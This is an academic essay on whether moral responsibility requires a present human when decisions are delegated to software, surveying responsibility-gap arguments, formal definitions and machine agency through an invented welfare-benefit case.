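# Does moral responsibility require a present human? Responsibility for decisions delegated to machines

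## What does it mean to be responsible for a decision, and to be present at it?

To delegate a decision is to have someone or something else make it on one's behalf. Ministers delegate to civil servants, and patients to their relatives. Welfare offices, health insurers and armed forces now also delegate to software, sometimes with no person looking at a case before the decision takes effect. Philosophers disagree about who is to blame when such a decision does harm. Some argue that it can leave a responsibility gap, where it seems that someone ought to bear responsibility for the harm but no one meets the conditions for bearing it. Others hold that the people who built or authorised the system remain responsible. A separate dispute concerns the person subject to the decision, who may object, even if it was correct, that no human being considered her case.

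Nobody can settle either dispute without first fixing what "responsible" and "present" mean, and both words have several senses in ordinary use.

### Causes, duties and blame

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter on whether AI creates a responsibility gap, uses the example of a scientist who drops a glass tube of poison, killing several colleagues. If she stumbled because a fly got in her eye, she is only causally responsible for the deaths. If she meant to kill her colleagues, she is also morally responsible, and other people may rightly blame or punish her. Even before she drops the tube, she is responsible for the laboratory in the sense that her job includes sealing the room and checking the tubes for cracks.

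Duties of this kind are forward-looking responsibilities, whereas blame concerns what someone has already done. A welfare official has a forward-looking responsibility to check a claimant's income before she stops a payment, and she may later be responsible, in the backward-looking sense, for having stopped it wrongly. Blame is often fitting because the official neglected her duty, but one who checked carefully and was fooled by a forged payslip has done her duty and may deserve no blame for the error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* sets the forward-looking sense aside, giving the example of someone who says that the United States has a moral responsibility to assist Ukraine, which is a claim about what the country ought to do. The philosophers van de Poel and Sand add that blame and duty may require different types of control.

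Legal liability, by contrast, is exposure to punishment, or to an order to pay, under the law of some place. For serious crimes it follows moral responsibility fairly closely. Hart, in *Legal Responsibility and Excuses*, observed that advanced legal systems do not punish a person who, for example, was unconscious at the time or mistaken about what her movements would bring about. In other areas, either can exist without the other. An employer may have to compensate a customer for a clerk's mistake that no supervision would have prevented, and no court will hear a complaint about a forgotten errand for a friend. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, traces Hart's picture of responsibility back to two conditions in Aristotle, and most accounts of moral responsibility start from the same two conditions.

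### Control and knowledge

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that people deserve praise and blame for what they do voluntarily, and that an act can fail to be voluntary through compulsion or ignorance. An act is compelled when its source lies outside the person, who contributes nothing, as when a wind carries someone off. A person acts in ignorance when he doesn't know what he is doing, to whom, with what instrument, or to what end. For example, a man might set off a catapult when he means only to show how it works, or kill a patient with a drink meant to save him. A voluntary act therefore has its source in an agent who is aware of the circumstances.

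Aristotle sets narrow limits on when force or ignorance excuses an act. A captain who throws cargo overboard in a storm is under great pressure, but his act is closer to a voluntary one. Aristotle judges an act by the moment it is done, and any sensible sailor would choose to throw the cargo overboard at that moment, though nobody wants to throw goods away in general. He also distinguishes a man who acts because of ignorance from a drunk, who does not know what he is doing either, but whose ignorance comes from drinking.

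Modern philosophers have debated what a person must know to be morally responsible for an action. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) gives the example of John, who presses a wall button that starts a treadmill. Mary is standing on it, and she falls and breaks an arm. John seems blameworthy only if he knew what he was doing, what made it wrong and that someone might get hurt. Some philosophers add that he must have believed he could leave the button alone. If he thought the button was a light switch, he has an excuse, unless his ignorance is his own fault, perhaps because he threw away the instructions without reading them.

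Some philosophers, including Michael Zimmerman, think John is responsible only if he also had these things in mind as he pressed. On their view, a belief counts only if the person is conscious of it at the time. Their opponents reply that a babysitter seems blameworthy if she knows about an infant's allergy but forgets it and feeds the child the wrong food. They also object that on Zimmerman's view people could avoid blame by not thinking about what they do. That objection has some force in a large office, where people can easily get into the habit of not thinking about the person behind the form.

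### Guidance control

Control is harder to pin down than knowledge. One natural thought is that a person controls an act only if she could have done something else. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt published a case meant to refute it. Jones is considering whether to do something that Black wants him to do. Black can interfere with Jones's deliberation and will do so at the first sign of reluctance. Jones shows none, and acts for reasons of his own. He could not have done otherwise, and yet he seems responsible, because Black never did anything. (Critics reply that Black could be certain of what Jones will do only if something already determines it, and anyone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility will then deny that Jones is responsible.)

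John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza concluded from this that responsibility requires what they call guidance control. A person has guidance control of an act when the process that leads to it, which they call the mechanism, is her own and responds to reasons. Ordinary deliberation is such a process, unlike hypnosis or an irresistible urge. They apply the test to the mechanism rather than the person because of cases like Frankfurt's. With Black standing by, Jones would have done the same thing whatever reasons he had, but his deliberation, left to itself, might have led him to act differently if the reasons had been different.

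Fischer and Ravizza require the person to recognise reasons, including moral ones, in an understandable pattern, and her mechanism to be capable of acting on at least some of them. Requiring the mechanism to follow every sufficient reason would excuse ordinary wrongdoers, who often ignore good reasons. Requiring it to respond to only a single reason would admit people whose conduct makes no sense. Fischer and Ravizza's example, described in an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, is a person who would give up a basketball game if the ticket cost a thousand dollars, but not if it cost two thousand. Critics have asked why the standard should be higher for recognising reasons than for acting on them, and whether these powers belong to people rather than to mechanisms.

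We apply the test to a clerk by considering what she would have done if the file had been different. If she would have stopped the payment whatever the papers contained, the process she followed did not respond to reasons. The idea also appears in debates about machines. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven based their account of meaningful human control on it. Such control is strong enough to make a system's conduct respond to human reasons and to keep someone responsible for it.

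The requirement about moral reasons is important because a program may act competently without meeting it. A program that plays the video game Space Invaders adjusts its moves to the circumstances and, in a thin sense, knows which moves work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility* treats it as deeply implausible that anyone should praise the program for saving the Earth's cities. One possible explanation is that the program has no access to moral reasons. Philosophers who follow P. F. Strawson would call it exempt, like a very young child, rather than excused. An excuse shows that someone did not, on this occasion, flout a demand that others could reasonably make of her, whereas an exemption means that the demand was out of place from the start.

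### Attributability, answerability and accountability

An official who meets the conditions can be responsible in more than one sense. Gary Watson argued in 1996 for two senses, and David Shoemaker later distinguished three: attributability, answerability and accountability. An act is attributable to the official if it is her own, so that it reflects on her character or judgement, as when she stops a payment out of contempt for people on benefits. She is answerable for the act if others can properly demand that she explain and justify it. If the claimant asks why the payment was stopped, for example, the official owes her reasons. She is accountable if she can properly be blamed, sanctioned or required to make amends.

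Shoemaker distinguishes three kinds of responsibility and thinks that a person can have one without another. Attributability depends on the person's character, answerability on their judgement, and accountability on their regard for others. Talbert (2016) gives some of the resulting cases in a review of Shoemaker's book *Responsibility from the Margins*. Someone who slights another on a whim may be accountable even though the whim reveals nothing about her character. On Shoemaker's view, psychopaths deserve disdain for their cruelty, but not the kind of anger that demands acknowledgement, because they cannot take up the victim's point of view. Talbert doubts this last step, since people blame the dead without expecting acknowledgement from them.

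Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, rejects the division of moral responsibility into kinds. She argues that answerability is the only kind, and that accountability is just answerability where someone has violated an obligation to others. For Smith, a person is responsible for whatever reflects her own evaluative judgements, because it makes sense to demand a justification from her only for those things. For delegated decisions, this means that a press officer who explains a colleague's decision is not answerable for it in Smith's sense, however well she explains it. It also means that a person can be answerable even if nobody is in a position to ask her for a justification, because Smith requires only that the demand would make sense.

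### Four senses of presence

"Present" can mean at least four things. A nurse at a bedside is physically with the patient. A drone pilot at a ground station on the other side of the world perceives the people below the drone through a medium.

Attending at the time of decision is different from both. Randy, in a case by Samuel Murray and Manuel Vargas, has promised to pick up some bourbon on his way to work. His route takes him right past the shop, but he is thinking about a paper he is writing and drives on. His body was in the right place and his attention was not. (He still seems to owe an apology, which tells against the view that people are responsible only for what they have in mind at the time.)

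The remaining sense is making the judgement oneself, as a judge does when she weighs the evidence and fixes a sentence. A colleague who only reads the sentence out has not made the judgement, even if she stands in front of the defendant and attends to every word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes American judges who relied on computed risk scores in sentencing without fully understanding how the software produced them. These judges were in the same room as the defendant, but it is hard to say how much of the judgement was theirs.

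The same entry warns that distance can reduce how responsible a person feels. But a person who feels no responsibility may still be to blame.

### Three claims that people run together

Arguments for keeping a human in place often mix three claims:

1. Someone must be responsible for every serious wrong.
2. Only a present person can be responsible.
3. Institutions owe affected people a present decider.

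Any one of these three claims can be true while the other two are false: that some person is responsible for every serious wrong, that only a person who is present can be responsible, and that institutions owe people a present decider. If only the first is true, the responsible person may have been far away when the harm happened, and the people affected can insist only on correct decisions and a way to appeal. If only the second is true, nobody may be responsible for a serious wrong when nobody was present, and a benefits office may owe its claimants nothing beyond the right payment. If only the third is true, institutions owe people a present decider as a matter of respect, even though absent people can be fully responsible and some serious wrongs are nobody's fault.

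The word "must" adds to the confusion. "Someone must be responsible" can mean that someone always is, or that institutions ought to make sure someone is. If it means the second, and only a person who is present can be responsible, then institutions ought to have a person present at the decision. This argument is valid, but it rests on the need for someone to bear responsibility, not on what the claimant is entitled to. She might be entitled to a human decider even in a system where it was already perfectly clear who was responsible.

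Both claims about presence also depend on what "presence" means. If it means being in the room, then requiring presence for responsibility would clear every general who orders an attack by telephone. The requirement would not clear them if presence means having made the judgement.

### A welfare case under five arrangements

Ruth Hallam, an invented claimant, lives on a monthly benefit. A former employer pays her a lump sum of back wages, and the welfare office records it as regular monthly income, which puts her over the income limit. The office stops the benefit. She is still entitled to it, and a letter from the employer in her file explains the payment. By the time the office corrects the mistake, she has missed two months' rent. The five arrangements below all involve this same error and harm, and differ in who, if anyone, is present.

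| Arrangement | Bodily with her | Perceives her through a medium | Attends at the time of decision | Makes the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An official across the desk | Yes | No need | Yes | Yes |
| The same official by video | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An official who reads only the file | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| An official who approves a machine's recommendation in ten seconds | No | No | Briefly | Unclear |
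| A system acting alone under a rule set a year earlier | No | No | No | No one, in her case |

Some of these entries need explaining. A file is a medium of a sort, but the official who reads it learns about Hallam without seeing or hearing her. The approving official spends ten seconds on the case and looks more at the recommendation than at the papers behind it. Whether such approval amounts to making the judgement is a separate question. In the case where the system acts alone, a committee had agreed a year earlier that the office would stop any benefit once recorded income passed the limit. That was a judgement, but the committee's members were thinking about claimants in general, and none of them had heard of Ruth Hallam.

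## Does handing a decision to a machine leave no one responsible?

When a system acting alone stops Ruth Hallam's benefit, no official has looked at her case. But the manager who bought the system, the committee that agreed the rule or the programmer who wrote the code might still be at fault. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that when a machine keeps learning while in use, there may be nobody to blame for what it does.

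### Machines that learn

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives in the light of them.
2. The maker or operator of a machine controls what it does only if she can predict it.
3. Nobody can predict what a learning machine will do in a particular case, because it changes its own rules as it runs.
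4. Therefore neither the maker nor the operator is responsible for what it does in that case.

The requirement of control restates Aristotle's two conditions. Matthias ties control to prediction through the instruction manual, which describes how the machine will behave and so transfers control of it, and responsibility for it, from the maker to the operator. The manual can be unwritten, as it is for a candle. Someone who burns her house down with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes the manufacturer is, because nobody expects candles to explode. Sometimes neither party is responsible. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover through a sandstorm, when radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole, she isn't to blame and the public bears the loss.

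To support the claim about learning, Matthias traces the history of programming. A programmer who writes out every instruction can inspect and correct each line. A neural network stores what it has learned in a mass of numerical weights that nobody can read as rules, so its makers can only test it and observe what it does. A system that learns by trial and error while in use keeps changing after the tests, and must make mistakes to improve. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss a meeting. The lift's maker might be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the minimum, but could not have foreseen this particular delay.

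The argument depends most on its second premise, which requires prediction of the particular act. The lift's maker knows that lifts of this type will occasionally strand someone. Matthias dismisses this kind of statistical knowledge in a footnote because it is no guarantee against errors. But people are often responsible for harms they could foresee only in general. A drunk driver doesn't know whom she will hit, or whether she will hit anyone, but she is still to blame if she kills someone. Philosophers who hold absent makers and operators responsible argue from cases like this.

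Matthias can reply that the drunk driver was not justified in taking the risk, whereas the makers of useful machines often are. One of his examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Its programmers made it err towards false alarms because a missed cancer is worse, and a healthy patient then suffers a terrible fright. The programmers seem to have done the best they could, but it is hard to see a responsibility gap here, because a gap requires that someone seem responsible. If the precautions were reasonable, the false alarm looks like the lost rover, a misfortune with no culprit, and otherwise the programmers are at fault. Matthias needs harms where everyone took reasonable care and blame still seems due, and his own examples supply few of them.

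He also rejects the obvious remedy of having an expert check every diagnosis. The clinic uses the machine because it has no expert.

Hallam's case does not have the gap Matthias describes. The rule that stopped her benefit was fixed, and anyone who read it could have predicted what would happen if a clerk entered a lump sum as monthly income. Suppose instead that the office replaces the rule with a system that learns from past files and keeps adjusting itself. After some months, the system starts treating any single large payment as a sign of steady wages. This would create Matthias's gap, because no one wrote the new rule or knew of it until the letters went out.

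### Weapons that choose their targets

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft, directed by an artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the system bombs them for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did the same would face a charge of war crimes.

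Sparrow thinks a war can be fought justly only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, especially those of civilians. He argues that killing people without meeting this condition treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and why they were killed. He allows for accidents but objects to weapons that typically leave no one responsible. His claim that someone must be responsible means that armies ought to make sure someone is. This explains why he concludes that using such weapons is wrong, while Matthias asks only for new moral and legal practices.

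He then considers who might be responsible, starting with the programmers. They would be at fault if they had been negligent. But they may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets, and in any case an autonomous system can make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do.

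Commanding officers already answer for shells that land off target, and Sparrow accepts that they are likewise responsible for existing weapons, which are only somewhat unpredictable. He denies that this extends to a machine that really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders influence what it does without determining it. At some point, he argues, it becomes unfair to blame her for the machine's choices.

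The remaining candidate is the machine itself. Sparrow holds that to be responsible is to be a fitting object of punishment or reward, and that punishment must make the offender suffer. An army could dock a robot's wages or take it apart, but this would be punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that could move people to sympathy, and for which they would owe it an apology if it proved innocent. He believes machines will never meet this condition. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection and credits Sparrow with its fullest statement.

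Sparrow's argument depends on a middle ground between tools and persons. He holds that if an agent acts autonomously, nobody else is responsible for what it does. He also holds that a machine can be autonomous enough to relieve everyone else of responsibility without being able to bear any itself. He compares such machines to child soldiers, who make real decisions that their commanders don't control but are too young to fully grasp what they are doing.

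The comparison can equally support the opposite conclusion. If a commander armed children and they killed civilians, most people would blame him, and would blame him more severely because he had handed the killing to people who could not understand it. If that is right, a subordinate's limited autonomy does not excuse the person who deploys that subordinate. Sparrow himself leaves the key notion vague, writing that the sense in which an autonomous machine "could" attack the wrong target must remain somewhat mysterious.

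He grants that requiring a human operator to approve every attack would avoid the problem for a while, but he doubts the rule would last, because combat is getting faster and enemies can jam the link to the operator. Approval also wouldn't always help. A fighter pilot may fire based on icons that a computer has already sorted into friend and foe, and if the computer was wrong, it isn't clear that the pilot is to blame.

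### Four gaps in one welfare office

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias and Sparrow's focus on blame is too narrow and that learning machines are not the only cause of responsibility gaps. Bureaucracies and companies could leave everyone with an excuse long before they used artificial intelligence.

A culpability gap exists when something goes wrong and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. In Hallam's case, the employer reported the back wages correctly, a contractor's software copied the figure into the field for monthly income, a supplier trained the model on files from several agencies, and the office ran the model as the supplier advised. Each might truthfully say that it could not have foreseen the result. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can count on an excuse will take less care, and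 that victims will find it harder to get compensation.

The moral accountability gap, as they call it, concerns explanation. In their example, a doctor cannot explain a diagnosis to a patient because a program produced it. (Moral accountability in this sense is close to what Shoemaker and Smith call answerability.) Suppose Hallam rings the office. The clerk can see that the system stopped the payment but not why, so she cannot give Hallam a reason. The lack of an explanation would be a loss to Hallam even if the decision had been correct.

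Public accountability is officials' duty to explain themselves to a forum, such as a parliament, that can question and judge them. Caseworkers who met claimants in person used to have wide discretion. Much of it has moved to programmers and data analysts, whose work the public rarely sees and who often work for private firms. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes contractors who could not or would not explain failures in the welfare systems of some American states. If legislators ask why Hallam and hundreds of others lost their benefits, the office may refer them to its supplier, and the supplier may refuse to disclose how the model works.

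The active responsibility gap arises before any harm. People who build or use a system may not realise they have a duty to prevent it from hurting anyone, or may lack the skill or the will to fulfil that duty. The engineers in Hallam's case might think their job is to catch overpayments and that wrongly flagged claimants are the office's concern, while the office assumes the engineers have tested for wrong flags.

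Of these four gaps, only the culpability gap threatens the idea that someone is to blame. The two accountability gaps are failures to explain decisions, and a law that forces suppliers to open their models to inspection might narrow them. An active responsibility gap often removes an excuse. If the engineers should have thought about people like Hallam and didn't bother, they are culpable for what followed.

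When we do not know who is responsible, we can also easily conclude that no one is. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of treading on chewing gum in the street, where somebody is certainly to blame but has long since gone. The same chapter describes the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crewman had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the designers had fitted no warning lights. Several people were responsible, but it was hard to work out how much each had contributed. This is known as the problem of many hands, and many harms caused by automated systems may be cases of it.

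### The wish to punish someone

Hallam may want her rent money, and she may also want someone to be punished. Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), treats these separately. Lawmakers can get her compensated without finding anyone at fault, by setting up an insurance fund or imposing strict liability, which makes a party pay whether or not it was careless. It is harder for them to find someone who deserves punishment.

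Danaher argues that as robots cause more harm, people will look for someone to punish and often find no suitable candidate. The robots lack the mental capacities that blame requires. Their makers will rarely have intended the harm or been reckless or grossly negligent, and he thinks ordinary negligence is not enough to justify retribution. Any blame that does reach them will be spread over a large team and fall short of the seriousness of the harm. He draws on psychological research to support the claim that people will look for someone to punish. In experiments, people punish those who break a group's norms even when doing so leaves them worse off. Carlsmith and Darley found that people, even those who say they favour deterrence, tend to match punishment to blameworthiness.

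Danaher himself raises the objection that retributivists want the guilty to get what they deserve, so if nobody is guilty, nobody has escaped punishment. He agrees, but the gap he describes is between the punishment people want and the punishment anyone deserves, so it can exist without any moral failure. The danger is scapegoating. Hallam's neighbours, for example, might turn on the caseworker whose name was printed at the bottom of the letter.

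People might also satisfy the wish by blaming the machine. Kim and Hinds found in 2006 that people held a delivery robot more responsible when it had more autonomy, and less responsible when it explained what it was doing. Neither finding eases Danaher's fear that firms could design robots to attract blame the firms deserve.

In the welfare office, however, someone may deserve blame. The letter that explained Hallam's payment was in her file. A committee that approved a system unable to read such letters, and kept it running after other claimants had complained, would have been grossly negligent by most standards. So whether there is a retribution gap depends on what people knew and ignored, and the use of a learning machine doesn't settle that.

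### A formal definition

Logicians have defined responsibility gaps exactly, for decisions to which several parties contribute. Two recent papers are Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, and Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*. In both, each agent acts once, in a fixed order, knowing what the earlier agents did. A formula γ states the requirement that the agents must not violate. Agent *i* is responsible for a violation if γ turns out false and *i* had some act available that would have made γ true whatever the later agents did:

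R*ᵢ* = ¬γ ∧ ∃v*ᵢ* ∀v*ᵢ*₊₁ … ∀v*ₙ* γ

Here v*ᵢ* is agent *i*'s choice, *n* is the number of agents, and the choices of earlier agents stay as they actually were. The responsibility gap is the set of all combinations of acts in which γ is false and no agent is responsible.

Suppose a machine can propose to stop Hallam's benefit (*m* = 1) or leave it alone (*m* = 0). A caseworker then objects (*a* = 1) or stays silent (*a* = 0), and after her a supervisor objects (*b* = 1) or stays silent (*b* = 0). The office drops a proposed stop only if both object. The requirement that Hallam keep her benefit is γ = ¬m ∨ (a ∧ b). If the machine proposes a stop, there are four possible combinations of responses from the caseworker and supervisor.

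| Caseworker | Supervisor | Benefit | Official who could have guaranteed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Objects | Continues | No violation |
| Objects | Stays silent | Stops | Supervisor |
| Stays silent | Objects | Stops | Neither |
| Stays silent | Stays silent | Stops | Neither |

In the last two rows, neither official is responsible. The caseworker could not have guaranteed payment, because the supervisor might have stayed silent, and the supervisor could do nothing once the caseworker had stayed silent. Jiang and Naumov discuss a real example from many American states, where a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If the board refuses and the prisoner later proves to have been innocent, neither the board nor the governor is responsible under the definition.

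The machine, however, could have guaranteed payment by proposing nothing. It therefore meets the definition whenever the benefit stops, so if it counts as an agent, no row has a gap. The last two rows are a gap only if we assume that machines cannot be responsible. Jiang and Naumov include artificial agents in their models, but add in a footnote that for now responsibility for what these agents do should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers.

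*Higher-Order Responsibility* offers another way to close the gap. The caseworker could have objected, which would have ensured that either the benefit continued or the supervisor was responsible for stopping it. She is therefore second-order responsible, which means responsible for the fact that no one is responsible. Jiang and Naumov give the more everyday example of a conference chair who assigns nobody to review a paper. They prove that if *n* agents each act once, one after another, then for every violation some agent is responsible at order *n* or lower.

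The other main results concern how hard it is to check a procedure for gaps in advance. A procedure has no gaps if *for every* combination of acts that leads to harm *there is* an agent with an alternative act that would have prevented the harm *for every* later response. Complexity theorists rank problems by how many such layers alternate, and Jiang and Naumov prove that this one is Π₃-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem with three layers of this kind. They call it diffusion when two agents are responsible for the same harm. Checking that a procedure has no diffusion is Π₂-complete, and so, to their surprise, is checking that it has neither gaps nor diffusion. For gaps of order *d*, the problem is Π₂*d*₊₁-complete, so each further order adds two layers. On standard assumptions, no efficient general method exists for any of these checks. Inspecting every row of a table works when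 there are four, but a procedure with fifty yes-or-no steps has about a thousand trillion rows, too many to inspect one by one.

These theorems concern the power to prevent an outcome, which is very different from blame. Jiang and Naumov describe how Naumov's uncle braked for a yellow light and a lorry hit his car from behind. The uncle could have avoided the collision by driving on, but the lorry driver could not have avoided it, so under the definition only the uncle, who was injured, is responsible. The definition also requires that the person could have done otherwise, a condition Frankfurt attacked with the case of Jones and Black.

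Some logicians define responsibility differently, which changes the answer about Hallam. They hold an agent responsible if her act guaranteed the outcome. Once the machine has proposed the stop, a caseworker who stays silent guarantees that it goes ahead, so under this definition she is responsible and there is no gap in the table.

### Could the machine be responsible?

If machines can be responsible, we can close the gap without finding a human culprit. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders came close to this view in 2004 when they defended "mind-less morality", which Véliz (2021) quotes and disputes in *Moral zombies*. Floridi and Sanders count a program as autonomous if it can change its state without direct response to interaction, and as morally accountable for a good or evil act if it is the source of that act. But they add that to be morally *responsible* it would also need the right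 intentional states. Using their account, the office could identify the system that wronged Hallam and repair it or switch it off, but the system still wouldn't be a fitting object of her resentment.

Christian List goes further in *Group agency and artificial intelligence* (2021), tentatively concluding that artificial systems might, under certain conditions, be responsible for what they do. He compares some of them to companies, which are also non-human agents that pursue goals and affect people's lives, and which many people accept can be responsible for their actions. He would have regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if their designers have made them function as moral agents or someone has agreed to take over the liability. *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, a published comment on List, objects that requiring machines to be moral agents is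 too onerous, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality.

Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, reject the comparison with companies. One difference is that a company consists partly of people, who can understand a complaint, feel ashamed of what the firm did and change its policy, while a program has no such people inside it. Even with companies, Danaher observes, people are seldom content to see only the company punished, and after the financial crisis of 2008 many wanted individual bankers to suffer. Law could still treat a program as a party, and Matthias (2009), in *From coder to creator*, proposed five criteria for a purely legal responsibility of machines. Such a status might settle who pays Hallam without settling whether anyone wronged her.

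Véliz argues that no algorithm can be morally responsible because none is sentient, meaning able to feel pleasure and pain. In her view, a responsible agent must be able to act for moral reasons, which requires valuing things, and only a being that feels can value anything. She imagines a "moral zombie", a creature that behaves exactly as people do but feels nothing. Someone asks the zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that it has responded to the person's reason, since it has no idea what pain is.

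Critics may say that a machine that always behaves like a moral agent is one. Véliz answers that programmers can give a machine only proxies for moral reasons, such as a rule against making people cry, and that proxies fail in unexpected cases, as when a nurse has to vaccinate a child. She adds that calling algorithms responsible would let the people behind them escape blame. That is a good reason to be careful about calling algorithms responsible in court or in a newspaper, but it does not affect whether they are.

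Véliz's other evidence is mixed. She argues that intelligence isn't enough, because psychopaths can be highly intelligent and still fail to appreciate morality. But psychopaths feel pleasure and pain while lacking guilt and sympathy, so their case supports a requirement of moral emotion more directly than one of sentience. Fischer and Ravizza's test also has no explicit requirement of feeling, and Véliz and her critics disagree about whether an unfeeling process could pass it.

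Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser raise two similar objections to autonomous weapons. The first is that no set of rules can capture moral reasoning, which counts most heavily against machines that follow written rules. The second is that a machine cannot act for the right reasons, even when it does the right thing. Reasons might matter because we can still fault an official who pays every claimant correctly but does so only out of fear of her supervisor. They think a machine's lack of right reasons counts against using autonomous weapons but is not always decisive. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* replies that both objections are flawed and that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle.

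The objection from right reasons is against handing the decision to a machine in the first place. It doesn't show that nobody is responsible when a machine errs. It also doesn't show that the official's claimants lost anything, since they all got their money.

Sparrow and Véliz agree that an agent must be capable of being hurt or pleased to be a fitting target for punishment, and *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* accepts this too. The chapter doesn't rule out that machines will one day meet this condition. If a scientist replaced a person's neurons one by one over a month with chips that do the same work, it would be hard to name the moment at which pain would stop. But dogs feel pain and nobody blames them for breaking a vase, so the ability to suffer would not be enough to make a machine responsible.

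### What competent language models change

Véliz wrote that we can't persuade an algorithm with good reasons and can only program it differently. Large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text, have made this claim harder to defend. A user can give a model Hallam's file, point out the employer's letter and get a new recommendation, with a sensible explanation of why back wages aren't regular income and why a missed rent payment matters. These models also weaken the objection that no rulebook captures morality, since nobody gave them a complete rulebook.

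By Fischer and Ravizza's standard, this one changed answer is weak evidence of responsiveness to moral reasons, because the answer might have changed after any confident objection. A better test would include bad reasons too. If the model also restores the benefit when the prompt says that the letter is on blue paper, the quality of the reason made no difference.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, describe a related problem with AI agents, which plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A manager can ask a human subordinate whether she sees why something matters, and correct her if she doesn't. With an AI agent, such a conversation may not change the dispositions behind its behaviour. Baum and colleagues therefore hold the person who sets the agent's terms answerable for the results, even if that person was not at fault.

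A model that passed every test of judgement might be answerable in a limited way. Hallam could ask it for its reasons and get good ones, provided those reasons had actually produced the decision. The model would be harder to hold accountable, because it has no money to make amends with and there is little reason to think it minds being blamed. An office still has good reason to want this kind of competence, which is evidence about how well a system will decide.

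Improving the machines may also make blame harder to place. When a system with a long record of sound decisions gets one wrong, the official who relied on it has a much better excuse than an official who relied on a system known to be poor. Better machines could therefore make cases like Hallam's rarer and leave fewer people at fault in the cases that remain.

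## Can people who were absent when the harm was done be responsible for it?

People often blame someone who was far away when the harm happened. A soldier who buries a mine beside a footpath is to blame if it kills a farmer the following spring, even if the soldier is asleep at home by then and has forgotten the path. A commander who orders the shelling of a village is to blame for deaths she never sees. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, describe an industrial plant where the safety officers and managers fail to put crucial protections in place, and a machine breaks down and injures a worker. The operators on duty have an excuse because the protections were not their job, but the officers and managers have no excuse, even if they were nowhere near the machine.

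A drunk driver is absent in a different way. She is at the wheel when she hits a pedestrian, but by then she may be too drunk to notice him or brake in time. Her physical presence does little to explain why she is to blame.

### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

Philosophers usually explain such cases by tracing, which means looking for an earlier moment when the person still had control, such as when the driver, still sober, set off for a party with no way of getting home except driving. She is to blame for the collision if she could have chosen differently then, if she should have known that her choice might lead to this kind of harm, and if the harm resulted from that choice. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call this indirect blame. They add that the person who made the earlier choice need not be the one who does the harm, since someone who sabotages another person's car may be to blame for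 the crash.

Tracing fails when nobody could reasonably have expected the harm. Suppose that in 1998 a programmer gave the welfare office's database a single field for income, because caseworkers then read every file and could see which payments were regular. Twenty-five years later the office connects a system that reads only that field, and Ruth Hallam loses her benefit. A second field would have prevented this, so the programmer's choice is among the causes. But he had no reason to think anyone would use his database this way, so he isn't to blame. An investigator would have to look for a later choice, such as the decision to connect the system without checking what the field contained. If everyone who made a later choice also took reasonable care, the investigator will find nobody to blame.

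Tracing is harder when people acted in ignorance, as the committee would have if it never thought about lump sums when it set the rule. Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, describes two accounts of when ignorance is a person's own fault. Michael Zimmerman thinks it is only if it results from an earlier act that the person knew was wrong. On his account, the committee would be to blame if its members had skipped a consultation with caseworkers that they knew they should hold, but not if it had never occurred to them to consult anyone. George Sher thinks people can be responsible without ever having been aware of doing wrong, provided their ignorance comes from the beliefs, desires and dispositions that make them who they are. Sher, unlike Zimmerman, could therefore blame the members if they overlooked lump sums because they had little interest in claimants' lives.

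Sher's account seems closer to how people judge careless officials, but it is harder to apply, because one can rarely tell from the minutes of a meeting whether an oversight came from indifference or from a long agenda.

### Machines as junior partners

Some critics of the gap argument think it exaggerates how independent the machines are. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, accepts that a self-driving car is a limited kind of agent, because it pursues goals, responds to its surroundings and follows traffic rules. But the passenger chooses the destination, designers and lawmakers set the standards of driving, and somebody can stop the car or change its software. The car also can't defend its conduct or take criticism. Nyholm concludes that it acts in collaboration with the people in charge of it, and that they are responsible for what it does.

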